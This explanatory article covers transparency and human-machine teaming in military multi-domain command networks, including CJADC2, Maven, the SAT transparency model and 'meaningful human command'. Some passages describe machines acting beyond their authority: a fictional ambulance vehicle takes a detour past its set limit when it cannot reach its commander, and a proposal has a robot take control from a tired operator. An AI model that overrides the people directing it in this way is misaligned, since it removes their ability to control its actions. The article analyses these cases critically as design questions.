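# Transparency in human-machine teams within multi-domain military command networks

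## What are multi-domain command networks and human-machine teams?

A multi-domain command network is a set of communication links and software that joins the sensors, commanders and weapons of a country's land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, so that one force can act on what another has detected. Human-machine teams within these networks consist of people and autonomous components that depend on each other to complete a shared task. An autonomous component is any part of the network that selects its own actions or recommendations, such as a drone that picks its route or a program that ranks targets. Its operator is the person who tasks, supervises or relies on it.

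An operator in a multi-domain network may receive a recommendation from software that another military service bought and she has never trained with, and she may have only minutes to accept or refuse it. Many researchers propose transparency as the remedy, meaning an interface that lets her understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

### Why the services built separate networks

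Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over forces by deciding what they should do, ordering it, following what happens and correcting it. C2 activities include choosing and ranking targets and moving a supply convoy out of danger. A domain is an area in which forces operate, namely land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. A service is a branch of a country's armed forces. The United States has six (Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard), which do not correspond one to one with the domains. For example, the Navy flies fighter aircraft, and every service defends computer networks. In military usage, "joint" means more than one service and "combined" means more than one country.

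Much of the public evidence on why these networks are hard to build comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, describes how three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) prepare and equip forces for eleven combatant commands, seven of which are each responsible for a region of the world. The commands fight with what the departments supply, so the departments buy the radios but the commands have to make one service's radios work with another's.

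Each military department wrote its own requirements and developed its systems separately, and contractors kept their designs proprietary. The Department of Defense (DoD, now also called the Department of War) mostly put a weapon's individual performance ahead of its ability to connect with other systems. Secrecy separated systems further, because data at different classification levels sits on different networks. GAO found that a service short of funds also tends to protect its own programmes before joint ones.

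As a result, analysts in operations centres do what the auditors call "swivel chair" analysis. Data arrives from several systems on several displays, and an analyst turns from one to the next, collects what matters and types it into yet another system. This is slow and keeps data in separate pools that analytic software cannot search together.

### From JADC2 to CJADC2

In 2019, DoD set out its plan to connect these systems under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). At an early exercise in Florida that December, Air Force and Navy aircraft, a destroyer, an Army radar and a mobile artillery system shared data on simulated cruise missiles. The plan's first slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official later told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

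Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is hard to define. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes it as a long-term effort to connect military assets across the five domains. Officials have variously called it a warfighting function, an ability, and the art and science of decision-making, and have denied that it is an acquisition programme or has one defined end state. In October 2024 the team that coordinates the effort listed twelve functions that systems should perform. One that bears directly on human-machine teams is to generate courses of action (candidate plans to put before a commander) and select the best. GAO's summary of the list does not specify how much of the selection a person should do.

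The "Combined" in the current name, CJADC2, dates from 2023. Margie Palmieri, then a senior official in DoD's digital and AI office, explained that the department wanted to signal that it fights alongside allies all the time, according to Demarest's *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (2023). Sharing with allies is also one of five lines of effort in the implementation plan, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025). This sharing is difficult for reasons that engineering can't solve. For example, DoD cannot put Japan and Australia in the same network if both have data-sharing agreements with the United States but not with each other.

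Each military department runs its own programme. The Army's Project Convergence tests how data and communications can speed up the use of weapons. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System is part of a wider "battle network" that lets Air Force and Space Force commanders direct operations from scattered locations. The Navy's Project Overmatch supplies communications for ships and uncrewed craft spread over long distances, and ExecutiveBiz's *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* lists reliable C2 for autonomous operations as one of the project's goals. Combatant commands have also built their own systems, and officials at several commands could not tell GAO how their projects contributed to CJADC2.

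On 21 February 2024 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". It had grown out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, roughly quarterly events in which DoD's digital and AI office combines live data from existing systems in new ways. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Hicks declined for security reasons to reveal where the capability was or what it was for, so outsiders cannot check the claim. There is better evidence that particular experiments were useful. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one event. This is the command's own figure for speed, and there is no matching figure for accuracy.

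Fourteen months after the announcement, GAO concluded that DoD still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure progress towards it. GAO made three recommendations, and its web page for *Defense Command and Control* (2025) still listed all three as open in late July 2026.

The Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. In March, the deputy defence secretary had ordered officials to make it a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. DoD's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A licence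 agreement of 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and by late November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

The United States approaches the end of 2026 with a widely used common tool but no public measure of the larger effort's progress. The number of users is weak evidence that the services now act on each other's data. Relying on one supplier also has drawbacks, and officials told GAO in 2025 that they feared dependence on a contractor's AI software, which the auditors did not name. The Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control, has only a tentative target of 2032 for reaching 11 divisions and four corps, and it lacks the detailed schedule that GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) recommends. The commander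 of the first corps to receive it told reporters in October that the pace depends on resources outside his control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

NATO and China have similar plans. NATO's Multi-Domain Operations is a concept for coordinating the alliance's forces across all five domains and with non-military activity. China is pursuing Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) describes as China's own version of the American network or a countermeasure to it.

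### One detection, from sensor to action

*Connected combat* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025) illustrates what planners want with an example in which an Army radar detects incoming missiles, a Navy ship is tracking the same missiles, and an Air Force interceptor could reach them. Under the older arrangement, operators pass the warning along by radio calls and secure channels, which takes minutes. Linking the three systems remains a goal.

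The radar's software turns raw echoes into a track, a running record of an object's position and speed, and the ship does the same. Software in the network must then decide whether the two tracks describe one missile or two, and a mistake here passes unnoticed to later steps. If the software counts one missile twice, the force may waste an interceptor. If it merges two missiles into one, the second gets through. To identify the object, a program then compares its speed, height and course with those of known types and proposes a label. Machines have done nearly everything up to this point, though a person may check the label.

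The software then works out which ships, batteries or aircraft could intercept the missile in time and shows one or more courses of action on a commander's screen. The commander has the authority to fire and decides whether to do so, applying the rules of engagement, which set out what force the unit may use and when. She may also have information that the software lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is about to cross the line of fire. Once she gives the order to fire, the interceptor's guidance system steers it, sensors detect whether it hits, and the result appears on her screen so that she can fire again or stop.

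When missiles are seconds away, nobody has time for that sequence. The commander can instead set in advance the conditions under which a defensive system may fire, while the operator watches and can interrupt it. The commander's decision still governs the outcome, but it covers a class of cases, and she never sees the particular one.

In principle, planning an attack leaves more time per decision. DoD officials say that Maven helped them find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, which comes to about one target every three minutes across the whole force. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 with better AI. That would be about one every 17 seconds. None of these figures measures how often people rejected what the software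 proposed.

### Advisers, vehicles and teammates

Maven is advisory software. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track the outcome. In one of DoD's experiments, engineers joined two other data systems so that planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a proposed course of action. Planners had previously gathered the operational and logistics information separately and merged it in documents and slides. Bad advice from such systems does harm only if someone acts on it, and a planner who doubts it can check it first.

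A person has less time to deliberate when the machine teammate is a moving vehicle. The Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that in November 2026 the Air Force chief of staff counted their teaming with the F-22 fighter among the service's recent advances. Such an aircraft keeps flying while the pilot works out what it is doing, so failing to intervene also has consequences. The pilot needs to know what it will do next as well as what it has concluded.

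Armed forces like to call such machines teammates. A tool leaves all the coordination to its user, while a teammate does part of it by adjusting to its partner. A map display that shows where a drone is counts as a tool, even if its software is sophisticated. A drone acts as a teammate if it detects its pilot turning to meet one threat, moves to cover the other side and signals that it has done so. The word "teammate" can mislead if it suggests loyalty or common sense, which a machine may lack entirely. The definition of a human-machine team used here requires only that each side depend on the other for a shared task. For example, an analyst and a program form a team if she works from its ranking of targets and it updates that ranking from her corrections.

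### Awareness, trust and reliance

Studies of human-machine teams measure success using a few concepts from the psychology of automation. One is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A watch officer has it when she notices a new track, recognises from its speed that it is a missile and expects it to reach the harbour in four minutes. Interface designers have borrowed these three steps, most directly in the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sets out what a machine should show its operator.

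Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. For example, an analyst with calibrated trust knows that an image classifier spots trucks well in desert and badly in snow, and trusts it more in desert. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does. An operator may rely on a program she distrusts because she has no time to do the work herself.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a commander might accept the software's first choice of ship for one missile but reject it for the next because she knows that the ship has just left its station. Knowing how reliable the machine is on average is not enough to do this. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recommendations are right. If she accepts them all, she handles 90 cases correctly. If she rejects ten at random because she knows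 that about ten must be wrong, she will on average reject nine good recommendations and one bad one, and handle only 82 cases correctly. To do better than 90, she needs some clue, from her own knowledge or the machine's display, about which recommendations are wrong.

People can rely on machines too much in two ways. Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine that usually works. For example, a supervisor who has seen a drone hold its route on forty patrols may stop checking the map and miss its drift on the next one. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when an operator sees the label "hostile" on a track and never checks the transponder signal that identifies it as an airliner.

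## What do these networks require of a human-machine team?

Operators can learn when to rely on a machine by working with it over time, but those in a multi-domain network often have no such experience. They may also be working with strangers under a commander they cannot reach. Six conditions of the network each affect what people in the team must know, what machines must report and who may give orders to whom: fast decisions, teams formed at short notice, borrowed machines, changing roles, allies with different rules and unreliable links.

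### Fast decisions and unfamiliar teams

The planners of CJADC2 want to cut the time for making and carrying out combat decisions from days to hours, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023). Missile defence allows only seconds, so people and software have to divide the decisions in advance. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Hinote, a retired US Air Force general, suggests a division. People would decide whether to go to war, whether to allow lethal force and within what limits, and when to stop early. Software would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. It would also detect changes in conditions and suggest a response, and people and software would decide together whether to adopt it. Hinote calls these ideas hypotheses and expects some to prove wrong.

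The veto looks like the weakest part, because at the rate the XVIII Airborne Corps thinks possible with better AI, a single reviewer would have too little time to look for evidence the software has missed. At that pace, the operator needs to know the limits the commander set and recognise when the software exceeds them. The software should flag cases near those limits instead of asking for approval of every case, and the operator needs authority to change its settings as well as stop it. Hinote describes staff who work this way as "inside the loop". For example, they might notice that the software is using up scarce missiles because it has miscalculated their chance of success, and correct it while operations continue.

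People who train together build a shared mental model, meaning they understand each other's roles and can predict each other's actions. Teams formed at short notice need a quicker substitute. The US Army has two, which Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper on how commanders might work with AI. In a confirmation briefing, subordinate leaders restate the mission and the commander's intent so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including their routes, the risks and any resources they still need. Madison and colleagues blame the lack of face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit.

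A machine that joins a team at short notice can brief its operator in a similar way, by restating its task and showing its planned route before it moves. The operator also needs to know where it tends to fail. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* argues that people in military coalitions could judge an unfamiliar AI system better if it explained how it reached an output and estimated the output's uncertainty, but this claim still needs experimental support. Nobody in a new team knows from habit who directs the machine, so the commander should name one person to task it and tell everyone else.

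### Borrowed machines, changing roles and allies

Suppose the Navy lends a surveillance drone to an Army battalion. The soldiers receive the drone's video over a shared data link, but they do not know in what weather the drone misidentifies vehicles. In *Technology and Trust*, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), which advises NATO, cites a US definition of interoperability under which forces must use each other's services to "operate effectively together". To meet that definition, the Navy would also have to share the conditions in which it tested the drone and the failures it found.

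The drone should also report which limits its software enforces, since the Navy may have set them for a different mission. The battalion commander needs authority to task the drone, while the Navy has good reason to keep control of its software. If both can send it orders, it needs a rule for whose order to follow, and it must alert both when their orders conflict.

Such rules are hard to write while people disagree about the chain of command. McCarthy and colleagues surveyed twelve employees of one company, Sonalysts, who had military backgrounds and experience of C2. Five did not know how JADC2 teams were structured, and five described a grid in which each person belongs to both a domain, such as sea, and a function, such as missile defence. Half thought that the teams had a clear hierarchy, three thought that members had roughly equal authority under one director, and three did not know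 enough to judge. The sample is small, and the researchers told respondents without direct experience of JADC2 to answer from other command work. Still, the software of a machine that serves several commanders has to specify the chain of command.

Roles can also change during a mission. A pilot who is supervising a drone may come under attack and hand control of the drone to an operator on the ground. Mica Endsley distinguishes awareness of the task, of the machine and of the teamwork (Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*). A handover can weaken awareness of the teamwork, because the pilot and the ground operator may each believe that the other is watching the drone. The drone should therefore display whose orders it is following, and the transfer should take effect only when the new operator accepts it.

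In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), Madison, Novoseller and colleagues expect AI to give staff new jobs, such as checking sensor data for enemy deception. They cite an experiment by Ramchurn and colleagues in which a human-AI partnership scheduled a team's tasks best when one person mediated between the people and the AI. This supports having one person coordinate changes.

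Allies that share a drone may have different rules of engagement, and countries also differ on how much human judgment a weapon requires. If one country lets software confirm a target and another requires a person to do it, the operator must know which rule currently applies to the drone. A proposed target should come with a record of whose rules the software applied. Each country's commander can authorise only what her own country permits, so the drone may have to do less for one ally than for another. JAPCC expects the balance between people and automation in CJADC2 to vary with the context of a decision and the level of authority it needs. Among allies, that balance would also have to vary by country.

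### When the links fail

Once a machine loses contact, nobody can give it new orders. The commander must therefore choose in advance whether it will stop, return or continue, and its operator must know that choice. The machine must store its limits on board, record what it does and report as soon as contact resumes.

Researchers have suggested ways to keep a scattered force coordinated during such gaps. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues want software to help isolated units predict each other's actions, but acknowledge that existing methods are unreliable when each unit sees only part of the situation. Hinote would have commanders train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and give copies to subordinate headquarters before the fighting starts. A cut-off headquarters would then have a more detailed guide to the commander's wishes than a written order, but the copy could not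 reflect anything she decided after the link broke. Hinote expects anomalies when the software is first used in combat, and he wants subordinate staff to understand the commander's intent well enough to catch them.

### What three studies ask for

In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to examine the military use of human-AI teams. According to McCarthy and colleagues' summary, the Academies' report identified nine areas of work: training, transparency and explainability, interaction, trust, team processes and effectiveness, methods and models, situation awareness, bias, and the measurement of collaboration as part of fitting systems to their users.

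In their training agenda, the Academies placed the development of training content, and tests of whether traditional team training still works, within the first five years. They put training that calibrates people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away, although commanders who form teams at short notice need it now.

The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence (NATO C2COE) worked with JAPCC and the Swedish Defence Research Agency on Saylam, Bakx and colleagues (2025), *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*. The study combines a review of research and doctrine with interviews and two cases, Maven and Ukraine's Delta system. NATO C2COE lists the seven considerations that came out of it:

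- Treat the human-machine team as part of the whole system of people, procedures and technology, and do not bolt it on to old structures.
- Let roles, authority and the machine's level of autonomy shift where appropriate.
- Have people and machines learn from each other.
- Teach people to interpret, supervise and challenge what machines produce.
- Train in realistic conditions.
- Prevent people and machines from converging on the same way of thinking.
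- Keep practising the skills that machines take over.

Mutual learning is in tension with independent thinking, because software that learns a commander's preferences may stop offering her plans she would not have thought of. Saylam and colleagues propose regular outside checks and varied scenarios as a remedy. Participants at a workshop on their paper agreed that training was needed, and one group asked, "What is it exactly that humans can do better?" The division of labour in all these proposals depends on the answer, which may change as the software improves.

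Madison and colleagues (2025) expect software to prepare orders and plans with little oversight, while people keep critical decisions and assessments that require judgment. They foresee smaller headquarters staffs. They also describe OpsVision, a notional three-dimensional display with one mode for individual work and another for combining the staff's work around a shared picture.

The NATO study calls for authority to move more freely, while Madison and colleagues rely on a single responsible commander as the final safeguard for unity of effort, meaning that everyone works towards the same objective. Madison and colleagues also recommend "team design patterns", an idea from other researchers that could serve both aims. These patterns are reusable descriptions of who does what at each step of a task. If a commander approves one beforehand, authority can move quickly during the mission and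 everyone can still tell who holds it.

### Mission command for machines

Under mission command, the commander states what she wants to achieve and why, and subordinates choose how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back some 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has made it its command philosophy, though Western forces practise it in different ways. It suits conditions where communications are poor, because a lieutenant who knows that she is holding a bridge so that a convoy can cross can respond to an unexpected attack without asking for instructions.

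Hepworth and colleagues propose commanding uncrewed systems in the same way. They assess six principles of mission command and compare their conclusions with those in Bunker's 2020 study of armed robots, written for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | What it requires | Can it apply to machines? Bunker | Can it apply to machines? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
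| Shared understanding | Both grasp the problem and the purpose | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | The commander states the purpose, method and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result to achieve and leave out the steps | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
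| Risk acceptance | Both weigh the risks of acting and of not acting | Yes | Yes |

The more favourable answers rest partly on recent advances in AI and partly on a fictional story. In the story, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences rule out air evacuation. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to take him to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and she picks one that is partly under cover. She tells it to put concealment before speed, to report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and to notify her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back to her.

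The vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its authority, and it informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it has not got through, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves when the link returns, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

The story shows what such an order might contain, but it cannot show that a real vehicle would behave so well. A real order would also have to settle two points that this one leaves open. The commander did not specify what the vehicle should do if it could not notify her, so it fell back on her general aim of saving the soldier. It is also unclear whether the 7 per cent includes the delay the vehicle had already caused by slowing down.

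### Continuous supervision or command by intent?

Hepworth and colleagues present their model, meaningful human command, as a replacement for meaningful human control, an idea that arose from concern about autonomous weapons. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene in what the system does but need not steer it by hand. Drawing on earlier reviews, they list four things that definitions of meaningful human control have in common: the operator has enough training and information, the operator has the means and time to intervene, designers have tested the system thoroughly, and someone is accountable throughout the system's life.

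The best argument for continuous supervision is that nobody can foresee everything when writing an order. A human subordinate may notice that an order no longer makes sense and refuse to carry it out. A machine may keep pursuing a goal after the reason for it has gone, but an operator who is watching can stop it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers measure how well people understand machines but have not agreed how to define or measure a machine's understanding of people. A commander who delegates to a machine by stating her intent therefore lacks a good way to check that the machine has understood it. Supervision also makes it easier to hold someone responsible, provided that person understands what they approve. Madison and colleagues note that pressing a button because a computer indicates it does not count as meaningful control.

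The best argument for command by intent is that continuous supervision is often impossible. An enemy can jam the link, and constant observation may expose the force to attack. Where speed matters, requiring an operator to approve each step removes much of the benefit of autonomy. Military organisations also assign responsibility through command, so a general is responsible for thousands of soldiers whom she never watches individually. Direct human control does not guarantee good decisions. In 2015, as Madison and colleagues note, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after failing to identify the target properly.

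In practice the models overlap, since the vehicle in the story reports to its commander and asks for guidance when it can. They differ on what a machine may do when nobody can intervene. That should depend on what happens if the machine stops. If an ambulance vehicle halts, the patient may die. If an armed drone breaks off an attack, the result is often a missed target, whereas a mistaken strike cannot be undone. Hepworth and colleagues want their model to cover all military AI, but their story supports it best for missions like the evacuation, where waiting is dangerous. The case for requiring a live human decision is much stronger for attacks.

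An earlier proposal from Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, narrows the gap. Commanders would write advance control directives, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. Each directive would allow specific, tightly bounded actions in particular scenarios. This gives a machine less freedom than a general statement of intent, but people can examine each permission before the mission.

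### Is "teammate" the right word?

Hepworth and colleagues would give robots the equivalent of a rank, to show what each robot is suitable for and where it fits in the flow of information. They do not want soldiers to treat robots as people but recognise that this may happen. They imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming, and soldiers who conclude that it has grown fond of him. Soldiers who misread a machine in this way will predict its behaviour badly.

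SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports a different objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who draws on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Shneiderman fears that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do better, such as searching huge databases. Other critics argue that machines lack the self-awareness and rich mental models that a teammate needs. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for human factors researchers, gives the usual reply that search-and-rescue teams include dogs.

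Part of the dispute is about what counts as a team. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* discusses a definition by O'Neill and colleagues, under which people and a machine are a team only if the people recognise the machine as a member. By that test, a pilot who does not see her drone as a teammate does not form a team with it, however much each depends on the other. The looser definition based on shared dependence works better for command networks, because the pilot needs to know the drone's plans whatever she thinks of it. Bruni et al., who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the term "sidekick". The debate continues in the essays in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

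The critics' warnings are fair, but calling every machine a tool hides the coordination that the machine does for itself and therefore has to report. Soldiers may care more about who is in charge than about what the machine is called. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy with machines that people directed than with machines that gave the directions.

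## What does it mean for a machine to be transparent to its operator?

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as a quality of an interface that supports "an operator's comprehension about an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". Later military studies have built on this definition. An agent can be a robot or a piece of software, so the definition covers both the vehicles and the advisory programs in a command network.

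Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a screen that lists every sensor reading is not transparent if the operator cannot work out from it what the vehicle is about to do. Other writers define transparency as a state of the operator's mind. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes it as the operator's awareness of a machine's behaviour, reliability and intention. The two definitions differ when an exhausted operator overlooks a clear warning. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the interface could still be transparent and the fault could lie in her workload, whereas under Bhaskara's, transparency has failed.

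Transparency is meant to calibrate trust, so a good display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable machine. Chen and colleagues describe five possible outcomes when a machine gives advice. The operator can accept good advice, reject good advice, accept bad advice, reject bad advice and do something better, or reject bad advice and make a mistake of her own. A display that only shows that a plan is bad does not prevent the last outcome, because the operator also needs help finding a better plan.

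### Three sources of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues built the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from earlier work on people, software and trust. They took the three levels of situation awareness from Endsley, who applied them to a whole situation, such as an air battle. The SAT model applies them to the machine, because an operator who understands the battle may still not understand her drone.

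The belief-desire-intention model, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995, describes how a rational software agent works. Its beliefs are the information it holds about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. Suppose a supply vehicle has the belief that a road is blocked and commits to a longer route. An operator who sees only the turn may suspect a fault. If the display also shows the belief, she can check it against what she knows, for example that engineers cleared the road an hour ago.

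In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, Lee and See found that trust depends on a machine's purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built it for, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task, and performance is how reliably it does the task now and has done it before. Lee later proposed showing operators all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overload them.

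### Plans, reasons and predictions

Level 1 of the SAT model covers the machine's current state, goal, progress and proposed actions. For example, a prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles draws a proposed path on the map as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 covers the machine's reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Kilgore and Voshell, whose designs Chen and colleagues discuss, suggested showing each vehicle as an icon that is larger the sooner the vehicle could reach a target and faded if the vehicle lacks the right equipment. An operator can then quickly see why the software passed over the nearest vehicle. The Autonomous Squad Member, an experimental robot that carries supplies for infantry, places icons on a map of possible routes. Separate icons mark information the robot needs, such as signal strength; hazards,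 such as ground so rough that the robot might overheat; and advantages, such as a clear line of sight.

Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. It also covers the machine's limitations, such as its tendency to make errors in certain conditions. One design described by Chen and colleagues colours each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. If the weather report is red, the operator knows that any prediction based on it is doubtful.

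Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, because a person cannot understand something she has not perceived. The SAT levels are instead separate kinds of information, so a display can include one without another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted result, not the reasons.

The boundaries between levels are loose. Chen and colleagues list a machine's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They also place their display for lost communications under level 2, although it mostly shows plans. The display marks where contact broke off, where the vehicle was heading, where its program will send it in the meantime, and where it will go when contact returns. Bhaskara found similar looseness in five experiments, where displays at roughly the same "high" level added predicted outcomes in one case, uncertainty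 in another, and only the age of a report in another. The levels work well as a checklist for designers, but they do not measure how much an operator understands.

### How to show uncertainty

People judge probabilities badly. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but it cuts expected failures from five in a hundred to one. Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider ranges instead of single figures and to prefer graphics to numbers. They also recommend special training for operators in reading predictions.

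They acknowledge that the research behind this advice is unclear. In a study of automated air traffic control, colours and symbols that showed the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading helped people more than a single probability did. Adding the projected flight path to the display did not significantly improve accuracy any further.

Chen and colleagues also recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. This choice can change decisions because people tend to take risks to avoid a loss but play safe when they stand to gain. A commander who reads "80 per cent chance of success" may therefore choose more cautiously than one who reads "20 per cent chance of failure", although the odds are the same. Designers who follow the recommendation should tell commanders they have.

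### Two-way transparency

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, revised the model for machines that replan during a mission and work more closely with people. In their Dynamic SAT model, a machine's plans, reasons and predictions affect one another. In their example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. It chooses to go to the tree first, takes into account only what affects that journey, and predicts that it will reach the tree. An obstacle on the way changes the prediction. On its way to the sign, the vehicle avoids the obstacle, whose position it has learnt, but gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it adopts the new goal of getting out of the mud, which leads to new reasons and predictions.

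A display can show each SAT level separately, but the levels are connected in the machine's planning. If the vehicle changes its plan and the display still shows the old prediction, it will mislead the operator.

The revised model also makes transparency work in both directions. The machine shows the operator its plans and its understanding of her task and of who is responsible for what. The operator gives the machine her goals, reasons and expectations, and can correct it at any level. For example, a planning program may show that it took three constraints into account, and the operator may know from an intelligence report that one no longer matters. She can tell the program to drop that constraint only because the display showed her that the program was using it.

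Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, use "tellability" to mean a machine's capacity to accept information from people. They want people with local knowledge to be able to inform software that has learnt from few examples, as software in military coalitions often has.

The Autonomous Squad Member takes a first step toward two-way transparency by displaying what it perceives its human teammates to be doing. If the soldiers have taken cover and the display shows them as still marching, they can expect the robot to make a bad decision. Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that far fewer studies have examined how information passes from users to the machine than from the machine to users. The two-way model is therefore more of a design proposal than a tested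 account of what operators need.

### Lyons's model

Lyons (2013), a US Air Force researcher, had already argued in *Being Transparent about Transparency* that a robot should convey four "models" about itself and its surroundings, and two about the people it works with. Most of them have a counterpart in the SAT model.

| Lyons's model | What the operator should learn | Counterpart in the SAT model |
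|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why designers built the machine and what general rules it follows, including when it may override a person | Partial: level 1 shows the current goal |
| Task | The machine's goals, progress, abilities and errors | Level 1, with limitations at level 3 |
| Analytical | How the machine turns data into decisions | Level 2 |
| Environment | What the machine has detected about terrain, weather, threats and time limits | Levels 1 and 2 |
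| Teamwork | Who does which task and how much the machine may do alone | Added in the 2018 version |
| Human state | Whether the machine detects that a person is tired, overloaded or distressed | No explicit counterpart |

Lyons suggests that a robot with a human state model might recommend taking over more of the work when its operator is overloaded, or even take control if her fatigue threatens safety. Commanders would need to decide beforehand whether an armed machine may take control in this way.

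Lyons also expects training to provide part of the transparency. He thinks it can be crucial for understanding why designers built a robot and how it analyses data, and he warns against relying on studies in which novices use a robot only briefly. Chen and colleagues' definition, by contrast, covers only the interface. In a multi-domain network, an operator who borrows another service's machine may have missed the training, so her display or a short briefing has to supply what it would have taught.

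### Observable, predictable and directable machines

Researchers who treat robots as team members often also want them to be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that the operator can see what the machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change what it does. *How to make automated systems team players* has two basic requirements, observability and directability, and includes seeing what the machine will do next under observability. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) lists the three-part version as a transparency framework alongside the SAT model and Lyons's.

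Level 1 information makes a machine observable, and the reasons and predictions at the other levels help make it predictable. Information alone cannot make it directable. An interceptor missile could show its operator its target, path and chance of a hit but give her no way to call it back, even if she recognized a mistake.

Writers differ on whether transparency includes directability, the operator's ability to steer the machine. Some of the earlier work that Chen and colleagues cited in 2014 includes it, and the 2018 model has controls for adjusting the machine's reasoning. It is safer to specify control separately, because a service that asks a supplier only for transparency may receive a machine that its operators understand but cannot steer.

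### Explanations, records and shared data

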